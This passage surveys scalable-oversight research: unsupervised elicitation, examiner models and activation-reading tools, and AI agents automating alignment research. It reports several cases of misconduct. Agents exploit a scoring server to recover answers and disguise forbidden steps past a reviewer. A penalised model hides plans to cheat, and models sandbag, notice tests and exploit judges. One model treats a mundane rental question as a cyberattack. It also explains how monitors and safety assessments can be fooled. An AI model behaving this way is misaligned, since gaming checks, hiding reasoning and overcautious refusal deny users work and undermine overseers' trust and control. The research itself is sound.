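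The sum is high when the model can predict the label *y<sub>i</sub>* of each claim *x<sub>i</sub>* from the other labeled claims. *I* is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both being marked true. *α*, which usually starts at 50, sets the balance between the sum and *I*.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm searches:

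1. Label eight random claims at random and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, favouring unlabelled ones that are logically linked to claims already labelled. Sometimes pick a labelled claim again, so that early mistakes can be corrected.
3. Show the model the other labelled claims and give this one the label it finds most likely.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
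5. Compute the change in score, Δ. If the score rose, keep the new labels. If not, keep them anyway with probability *e*<sup>Δ/*T*</sup>.
6. Lower the "temperature" *T* and go back to step 2.

*T* starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after 1,000 rounds. At first, the search therefore has an 82% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 2, but after 1,000 rounds the chance is 21%. The higher chance early on lets the search escape from a bad start. When the search ends, the developer fine-tunes the model on the labels.

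Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposite claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is. Labelling one claim in each pair true and the other false gives four possible labellings. Two of them mix concepts, for instance by rating both honesty and cheating on tests as more harmless than their alternatives, so their labels are hard to predict from each other. The other two are coherent, and the one that favours honesty and correct code scores higher because it matches how the model already understands "harmless".

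| Task | ICM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% with true labels |
| Checking school-level mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% with true labels |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% with one person's label for each pair |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% with true labels |

Five annotators averaged only about 60% on the last task, so the algorithm drew out an ability that human labels would have obscured. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately.

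Wen and colleagues also used a variant to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. However, the scores came from another reward model, so they would not have revealed flaws that both reward models miss.

Much of ICM's complexity may be unnecessary. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested simpler alternatives in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. In one of them, the model labels the data, then labels it again with the first labels as examples in its prompt. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that this method produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute.

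### Consistent but wrong

Without labels, the training signal must come from the pretrained model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), repeated self-labelling and debate all search, exactly or approximately, for the set of answers to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. This works when the truth is the simplest pattern the model finds in the data. A model trained only on nineteenth-century physics could easily predict claims about the luminiferous aether from one another, so ICM would probably label them true even though the aether does not exist.

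People's preferences can also be too particular for a model to infer. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which a poem counted as better only if it mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. People still have to state preferences like this, and Wen and colleagues suggest writing them down as principles and using ICM to judge which reply follows them.

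Canavan and colleagues tested how easily several methods that use no labels, and others trained on labels for an easier task, learn a stronger pattern instead of the truth. To each mathematics problem, they added a remark that some character agreed with one of the solutions. The remark had nothing to do with which solution was right, but most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra exclamation marks lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods. In a test on statements by politicians and other public figures, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.

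The methods were also poor at detecting questions with no correct answer. When given a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, such as what the government ought to do, they assigned about the same confidence to both. Combining many predictors, or adding some labels from an easy task, helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM or weak-to-strong training, but both use the same source of information as the methods they tested.

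A developer would see no sign of such a failure, because the labels would be consistent, the model would be confident, and no answer key would exist to contradict it. By contrast, a student that copies a human supervisor's errors makes mistakes that a better-informed person could anticipate. Adding a confidence term to weak labels reduces the risk of copied errors but adds some risk of undetected ones, because it preserves the student's disagreements with the supervisor whether they are correct or mistaken.

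### From easy tasks to hard ones

In easy-to-hard generalisation, people label only the cases they are sure of, rather than labelling hard cases badly, and hope that the model extends the rule to the hard ones. The labels contain few errors for the model to copy, but the training data leave out the hard cases, which are the ones that matter.

Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with perfect labels, then tested them on puzzles of varying difficulty. Each puzzle has a difficulty rating based on how human players fare. The training puzzles were rated below a cutoff, which varied between 800 and 1300. The trained models generally improved on puzzles rated up to about 1500 or somewhat higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than the same models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse.

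Canavan and colleagues found a case where training transferred between much less similar tasks. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on claims that one number is larger than another, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. They measured how often it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 50%. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe scored 87%. When at least 99% of the available examples were safe, as they would be in real monitoring, no unsupervised method scored above 75%. But with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same probe scored only 67%.

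### How far to trust generalisation

Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, argued at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 about whether models would keep behaving well as developers scaled them up. Irving says Amodei thought they would if they were trained on plenty of good behaviour. Irving expects something like a phase change between human-level and superhuman systems, and all the training data comes from the human-level side.

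His distrust comes partly from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that avoided racism when answering factual questions but not when writing poems. The team had used almost only factual questions to train this behaviour, so the data fitted the rule "avoid racism when stating facts" as well as the rule the team intended. The usual remedy was to notice the problem and change the data or the algorithm, which requires someone who can recognise the bad output.

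The interviewer, Tom Reed, replied that Sparrow was a weak model by later standards, and that a much more capable one would surely apply "don't be racist" to poetry too. Irving accepted that generalisation probably improves with capability, but said "we shouldn't be banking on that to the degree that we are". He said Claude Fable had recently treated a mundane question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack.

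His counterexample is weaker than the original story. The rental question shows a model applying a safety rule too widely, which is annoying but much less dangerous than applying it too narrowly. There is also decent evidence for Reed's side, since larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes and the larger Llama model generalized the concept of truth much further than the smaller one.

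Still, capability alone doesn't determine which rule a model learns. A more capable model can learn either "don't be racist" or "don't say what the raters would object to" more accurately, and the two rules differ only where the raters fail to notice something. Reed's argument is convincing when the intended rule is the most natural reading of the data, as it probably is for Sparrow's poems, which were easy to recognise as racist. It is much less convincing for honesty about research that no person can check, where the raters' approval and the truth would often differ without anyone noticing.

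### Experiments a team could run now

Most of this work needs only open models and existing datasets, and AI agents have already run their own searches for better weak-to-strong methods. The more useful experiments now add what the original setup left out.

The most important omission from the 2023 experiments is a supervisor whose mistakes the student can easily predict. A team could test this by first fine-tuning the strong model on thousands of the weak supervisor's answers to unrelated questions, so that it learns to imitate that supervisor, and then running the standard experiment. If the model then recovers much less of the performance gap, the 2023 results provide little evidence about human supervision. Burns and colleagues also suggested having young schoolchildren label data for a strong model, which would be slower but would use real human errors.

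A team could test Reed's argument by deliberately reproducing the Sparrow accident. It would train open models of several sizes on factual questions alone to follow a rule, such as never inventing a source, then test them on verse, fiction, code comments and long research tasks. If larger models break the rule less often in every new setting, that supports Reed. If they improve only where a rater would have caught the violation, Irving is right to worry. The team should also count needless refusals, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look successful.

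An obvious test for ICM is to start from a model with a false belief. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* lists as an open question whether consistency training can correct a model that starts out misaligned. A team could fine-tune a model on invented textbooks that describe a wrong but coherent theory, run ICM on claims about the subject, and then add true labels a few at a time. Developers would learn how much human checking the method requires from the number of labels needed to overturn the theory. AISI also wants to know how a model could find the questions its answer should be consistent with. Advice on how to design an experiment lacks the obvious contradictions that a model can look for in mathematics problems.

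A reward model with good accuracy may not remain reliable when a policy is trained against it, and Burns and colleagues left open whether theirs would. A team could now test this by using a strong model trained on weak labels as the judge on mathematics problems with a hidden answer key, and checking whether the policy's accuracy falls as it did under plain RLAIF.

The method from Feng and colleagues needs a similar test, in which the small model is trained with a fallible judge instead of an answer key. The training run could be short, because the small policies in Wang's experiments learned to exploit their judges within 150 steps. Transferring the change to a larger model takes about four hours on eight graphics processors. If the larger model also learns to exploit the judge, developers would need to check the small model for reward hacking before using it to train other models.

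## Models trained to examine other models

An answer may not show how the model arrived at it. Suppose a developer asks a model to fix a bug, and the new program passes every test. The model may have fixed the bug, or it may have written code that handles only the inputs it expected in the tests. A critic that reads the program might catch the second case, but a judge would also want to know whether the model does this on other tasks and whether it behaves differently when it expects to be graded. Researchers are training models to answer such questions about another model, called the *subject*.

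The easiest evidence to obtain is the reasoning the subject writes before it answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring this reasoning but warned that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. That opportunity already seems to be shrinking. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

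### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the underlying problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture doesn't change. The owner wants the system to report the theft, which it may represent internally because it had to work out what would happen in the vault to predict the picture.

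The obvious method is to train a "reporter" that reads the system's internal state and answers questions, using cases where the owner knows the answer. But two reporters would do equally well in training. One translates the information in that state, and the other predicts what the owner would believe after looking at the picture. Their answers differ only when the owner is fooled, and the training data contain no such cases. Weak labels leave the same ambiguity. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and they found a counterexample to each one they proposed.

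### Training on experiments

More recent projects aim for less than a worst-case solution. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, set out a plan to train an examiner on the results of experiments that anyone can rerun. His non-profit lab, Transluce, would write each experiment as a short Python program. One program checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can:

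1. The program starts with a description of a kind of task, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
2. A language model writes 20 tasks that fit the description.
3. The subject does each task twice, once with a label marking it as a safety evaluation and once without.
4. Another model grades the skill of each reply from 0 to 10.
5. The program reports whether the average grade was more than 1.5 points higher without the label.

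This shows whether the subject sandbags on one kind of task, but an overseer wants to know which kinds of task to worry about. The program therefore prints the result first and the description of the task last. A model trained to continue these records is given a gap above 1.5 and has to predict what the tasks were. Ordinary next-word prediction then trains it to infer which situations produce a given behaviour.

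Steinhardt hypothesizes that every well-defined oversight question can take this form. Another of his examples tests whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. The program replaces the reasoning with a plausible alternative that leads to a different answer. If the model still mostly gives its original answer, the reasoning probably made little difference.

Transluce hopes to get about 100,000 programs by having a model adapt experiments from some 10,000 machine-learning papers. Running each program on 10,000 inputs would produce a billion records, or roughly a trillion tokens. The programs don't have to match the papers, because the training data come from running the code.

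The next stage uses RLVR to teach the examiner to find rare behaviours. The examiner proposes a distribution *Q* over prompts *x* and replies *y*, and its reward is the average over *Q* of

$$\log P_0(x) + \log P_S(y \mid x) - \log Q(x,y) + \lambda J(x,y)$$

The first term is higher for natural prompts, and the second is higher for replies the subject is likely to give. The third rewards variety. *J* is the judge's score for whether the reply shows the behaviour, and *λ* sets that score's weight.

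Steinhardt gives an imagined run in which the behaviour is switching languages mid-reply without being asked, and *λ* is 5. The examiner first tries prompts that request half an answer in Spanish, for which the judge's score is 0.09 and the first two terms are −29.7 and −13.8. It then tries everyday questions that contain a foreign phrase, such as a grandmother's saying. The judge's score rises to 0.44, and the two terms to −12.4 and −5.8. Leaving out variety, the total rises from about −43 to −16, and the judge's score accounts for less than two of those 27 points. A low *λ* therefore favours behaviour that users might run into by accident. An examiner would need a higher *λ* to find behaviour that only a strange trigger sets off.

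Finally, Transluce would train the examiner to take questions in plain language, such as whether the subject is gaming a task. The examiner would return a program, an explanation of why the program captures the question, and examples with their results. A person could then rerun the code instead of trusting the examiner's answer.

The plan, published in July 2026, contains no results, and Transluce does not appear to have published any since.

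### Turning activations into text

An examiner can also examine the subject's activations, the lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. These hold the information the model uses to choose its next words. An *activation oracle* is a copy of the subject trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a much wider range of questions than earlier teams had, then tested them on tasks unlike those in their training.

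Training an oracle requires activations whose content the researchers already know. The wording of a question can also push the oracle toward a particular answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple rewording shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10%. When the researchers asked one oracle why a model had answered a query about electronic locks in a particular way, its explanation, about memorable brand names, was made up.

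Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder, needs no questions and no known answers. One copy of the subject turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, measured by

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the rebuilt activation}}{\text{error from always guessing the average activation}}$$

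where both errors are mean squared errors. The finished pairs reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text preserved most of the information but not all of it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the texts described something the subject used by having Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme. The text for the end of the first line already mentioned "rabbit". They changed this to "mouse", edited related words to match, converted the edit back into activations and added these to the model. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

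The method also helped explain a real fault in an early version of the model, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports readings suggesting that Claude thought it was being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these readings against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote eleven sets of test questions to look more realistic. The readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise. The percentages themselves are less informative than these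 comparisons. In one test, the readings showed less awareness than the model openly stated, apparently because the team had sampled only 50 tokens from replies thousands of tokens long.

In a more demanding trial, an AI auditor investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. The auditor had to work out why the model behaved this way without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it. When the auditor could search the pretraining data, it often found the relevant documents almost immediately, and the tool did not help further.

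The texts also contain made-up details. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the original. The team therefore looks for themes that recur across neighbouring words and tries to confirm them by other means.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

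Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic is starting to base production monitors on tools that do this, though according to Lindsey the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Compute is a further obstacle. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so Anthropic considers it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. Tools that need less compute reveal less. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model is ready to put into words. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a version that more reliably picks up intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. *Returning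 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that even single neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours, although they usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

### Gaps in the training questions

Steinhardt writes that data from running programs "can never be 'wrong'". The program did produce that output, but it may not measure what its author intended. In the sandbagging check, the safety label might make the subject more cautious, which could lower its grade even if it hides nothing. A subject that recognises tests without a label might hold back both times, leaving no gap between its grades. The readings from SWE-bench suggest this is a realistic worry. The grader is also a language model, and the grades it gets wrong go into the data as if they were correct.

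A person who reads the program can catch some of these problems. The plan's own notes, for example, define a grader's output as a number between 0 and 1, so the gap could never exceed 1.5 and the program would never report sandbagging. This is surely a slip in an illustration, but a model writing 100,000 programs will also make slips, and nobody will read every program.

A missing experiment is harder to notice. Programs adapted from published papers will mostly cover behaviour that researchers have already thought to study. Activation oracles can also fail to put into words a concept that is present in the activations, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles. In a test cited in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), about half of the oracles' free-text answers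 on safety tasks were too generic to check.

One reply is that complicated behaviour may be made up of simpler parts. Gaming a coding test, for example, involves working out what the test checks, writing code that satisfies only those checks, and presenting it as a full solution. An examiner that has learned to recognise each part might recognise a combination it has never seen. The audit of the chocolate-loving model gives some support for this, because the hidden motive appeared in the texts even though the autoencoder's own training data never mentioned it. However, the autoencoder began as a copy of that model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the motive. When the team read activations from a later layer, the texts mentioned particular habits but not the motive that connected them.

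A developer should therefore treat a suspicious finding as a lead worth checking, and give much less weight to a clean report.

### What happens when the reading becomes a reward

Developers would like to use examiner models during training as well as to audit finished models, lowering the reward whenever the examiner detects that a model is gaming a task. But the model being trained can then learn to exploit the examiner, as it can other judges.

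When OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat in its reasoning, the model learned to cheat without writing about them. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding harmless-looking activations could have a similar effect. In related work, Shone and Dunlap tested methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge and found that most seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

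The examiner's text can become uninformative too. In some early runs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders drifted into garbled text even as their rebuilding score rose, because the second model could still decode it. Starting from a model trained to write summaries prevented this, but the team thinks enough further training would probably bring the garbled text back.

It is safer to use the examiner to find the cause of a problem, as with the untranslated Russian replies, and then correct the data, because the model gets no reward for how its activations look. A developer who keeps changing the data until the examiner finds nothing may still end up with a model whose faults the examiner can't detect, but a few such decisions put far less pressure on the model than thousands of training updates.

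An examiner used only for audits cannot supply the training signal that scalable oversight is meant to provide. A developer could train against one examiner and check the result with a second, built differently. With Transluce's approach, the developer could also rerun experiments on the changed subject and retrain the examiner on the new results, though it is unknown whether the examiner could keep up with the changes.

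### What a year could settle

Transluce's early stages are small enough to produce answers soon. The first needs a model with one to eight billion parameters and about 10,000 records for each kind of task. The second mixes around 100 kinds of task to see whether training on some improves performance on others. At both stages, Transluce should compare its examiner with an ordinary coding agent that has the same budget and the same access to the subject model. If the agent can design and run the experiments just as well, the special training adds little.

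Researchers could measure an oracle's false alarms and misses by testing it on models built to have known beliefs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes a step toward this. The researchers ask an oracle whether a purpose-built model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, and swap the order of the two words to cancel any preference for the last one. A team could build several such models by different methods, so that an oracle couldn't pass by recognising the traces of a single method.

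The most direct test for scalable oversight is whether an examiner's report improves a judge's verdicts. A team could give a weak judge the answers from a policy that has learned to exploit it, with and without the report, and score the verdicts against a hidden answer key. If the report helps, the team could add it to the reward, continue training, and count the steps until the report stops distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. That count would show how long a developer could safely train on the report. The experiment is feasible now because small policies like Wang's learn to exploit a judge quickly and Anthropic has released trained autoencoders for several open models.

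## Handing oversight research to AI systems

Testing an idea about oversight involves thinking of a method, writing the code, running the experiment and working out whether the method helped. AI agents can now do the first three steps with little human effort, so the tractability of a question increasingly depends on the fourth. A team can have agents try hundreds of methods and keep the best if a program can score each result reliably, but if a person has to judge each result, using agents mostly adds to the work that person has to review.

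### A search for weak-to-strong methods

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem with such a score. The agents had to train a model with 4 billion parameters to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, using only labels from a model with half a billion parameters. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, without the correct labels, and shared findings and code with the others. When an agent submitted predictions, a server returned the performance gap recovered (PGR).

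Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000.

Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. A fixed workflow also held them back, because it made them run full experiments before they had tested the idea with a small one.

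One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable each weak label is. Before any training, the strong model judges which reply in a pair is better. The method then estimates how often the weak model is right on similar pairs, and combines the two models' judgements using Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 60% chance of being better, but the weak label favours B. If the weak model is right on 90% of similar pairs, A's chance falls to 14%. If it is right on only 55%, A stays slightly ahead, at 55%. The strong model trains on these probabilities, and the method then repeats the estimate using the trained model's judgements.

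The team tested two of the best methods on other tasks, changing only their settings. The top method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about double the best human-tuned result for code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. When the team tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they drew out the base model's opinions badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking.

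The transfer results are better evidence than the 0.97. The agents could submit as often as they liked, trying many random seeds and keeping the luckiest. They also found ways to extract the answers, such as changing one prediction, resubmitting the rest unchanged, and using the score to tell which label was correct. On mathematics, one agent ignored the weak model and chose the most common answer to each problem. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.

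Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but some tricks that relied on patterns in the mathematics and coding data also worked well on the harder questions set aside for testing. So a test on unfamiliar questions from the same source may not expose a shortcut.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the weak-to-strong problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has one objective measure of success, performance gap recovered (PGR). The longer-term hope is that agents will find a weak-to-strong method general enough to train other agents to judge fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. This would be valuable, but nobody could calculate a PGR for that work, so the developer would have to trust that the method transferred.

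### Ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included deception, flattery of the user's opinions and reward hacking. For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research, proposed methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

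The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each one, the team calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed, as a share like PGR. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which drops more than an ordinary average when a method does poorly on one benchmark. If a method closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 35% but the geometric mean is 23%. If it makes no progress on the third, the geometric mean is zero. The team also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

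For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The improvement carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in Petri, an auditing tool that tests models in adversarial conversations. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the result did not generalise, so teams that use agents to search for oversight methods should probably score them on several tasks.

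For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not affect their performance.

The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. The result shows that agents can make up for ordinary ideas by trying many of them, not that they have better ideas than researchers. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the team paid people $150 an hour.

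A smaller trial came closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet 5 had optimised its data for the same audit, so the comparison probably overstates how well its data worked.

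A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. The monitor was partly Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so the true rate could be higher if it shares their blind spots.

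Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public benchmarks exist for them. They contrast these failures with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, which they describe as hard to supervise. Their results are therefore good evidence that agents can reduce a failure people already know how to measure, but weak evidence that agents can work out how to judge answers nobody can check.

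### Honest agents, misleading assessments

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan for agents to take over more of alignment research. Each generation of agents would study the next and help produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if every agent is honest.

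Assessment is difficult because it depends on fuzzy judgments, such as how much an honesty test on a small model reveals about a much larger one. Developers can't settle that question by giving the larger model a chance to cause a disaster and seeing what it does.

Training agents on reviewers' verdicts also changes which mistakes remain. Suppose 20 in every 100 studies contain a mistake reviewers would catch, and another 5 contain one they would miss. Training might cut the first group to 1 and leave the second at 5. Reviewers would see the error rate fall from 20% to 1% and might reasonably start checking less. The real rate would be 6%, and reviewers would miss most of the remaining errors.

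Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers would have less time for each study because agents produce so many.

Human research contains errors too, but later work usually exposes them. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that researchers may not get the chance to correct errors in alignment this way. Suppose that training fails to make a model capable 20% of the time, and fails to make it aligned 20% of the time. A company will notice when a model is too weak to be useful and fix the problem, but a misaligned superintelligence might take over before anyone could correct the mistake.

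Companies can correct misbehaviour in current models, and Irving accepts that this provides some evidence. He gives it less weight than people at the companies do because he expects behaviour to change as models pass human ability. If he is wrong about that, trial and error would catch many of the mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how models behave, each giving evidence that a model is not scheming. An error in that theory would undermine the evidence in all ten.

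For example, suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. Ten studies look for signs of scheming and find none. A safe model would always pass. Every study assumes that the model cannot tell it is being tested. If this assumption is true, each study has an independent 50% chance of catching a scheming model. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, in which case a scheming model would pass all ten studies.

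One study therefore misses a scheming model with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55, and each paper can report this figure correctly. A developer who treats the studies as independent calculates the chance that all ten miss as

$$0.55^{10} \approx 0.0025$$

but the correct figure is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 0.101$$

If *q* is the chance that every study misses, the probability of scheming after a full set of passes is *q*/(1 + *q*).

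| Studies passed | Probability of scheming, treating studies as independent | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

After ten studies, the developer's estimate is about 36 times too low, although no paper contains a mistake. Ninety more studies of the same kind would barely change the true risk, but one study that reduced the chance of the assumption being false from 10% to 1% would lower the risk to 1.1%. Agents that can produce a hundred studies in a week are therefore most useful if someone has them test the assumptions the studies share.

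Copies of one model are likely to produce similar research because they have the same weights and training data. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods that agents proposed to counter flattery used the same basic approach from the existing literature.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Its majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if the judges had erred independently, and it did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge. A standard formula for the effective number of votes is

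$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as 2.2 when *ρ* is about 0.39. At that correlation, a hundred judges would still count as fewer than three.

The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make mistakes that are more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more overlap in errors between accurate models, and between models from the same developer.

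A developer also cannot rule out shared errors by comparing studies two at a time. Suppose that three studies are each wrong half the time, and that either exactly one is wrong or all three are, with the four possible patterns equally likely. The errors of any two studies look independent, but all three studies are wrong together a quarter of the time, twice as often as if all their errors were independent.

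Measuring how much models' errors overlap also usually requires correct answers, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out. The study also tested verdicts read from models' internal activations instead of their written answers. These verdicts were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated (0.28, compared with 0.25 for written answers).

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current forms of debate and decomposition can handle this, because they combine subclaims as if assembling a logical argument. Prover-estimator debate allows for linked subclaims, but its guarantee for honest answers holds only if the argument is stable, and a shared assumption often makes an argument unstable.

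One remedy they mention is to draw a network showing which findings depend on which assumptions, as some engineers do for safety cases. This would fix the example above, but only because the assumption there is known. Another is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can read properly. The condensed version would be scored by how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from it. This would save reviewers time, but repeating a false assumption from the original research would not lower the score.

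### Proofs as a score

Irving thinks theory could be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof. This is a founding idea of his organisation, Resolution, whose launch post says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". An agent can't get a false theorem past a sound proof checker by trying another random seed or writing more persuasively. A proof also lists its formal assumptions, so it is easy to see when several theorems rely on the same one.

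Frontier models are already good at this kind of work. Resolution cites AI's 2026 disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart.

However, a proof shows only that a theorem follows from its definitions. Suppose an agent defines an honest answer as one that the judge would accept after a debate, then proves that training produces honest answers. The proof could be flawless even if the answers were false. Theorists would spot this trick, but a poor definition can be much harder to recognise. For instance, a checker could confirm a theorem about stable arguments, but this would not show whether real legal or scientific arguments are stable.

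Resolution accepts this limit. Its launch post says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that Resolution's proofs will concern models so simplified that experiments could always add confidence. Irving plans for people to look for the right definitions while agents prove conjectures, find counterexamples and run numerical checks. He thinks some of these problems could be solved within six months to a year if the mathematics turns out to be shallow.

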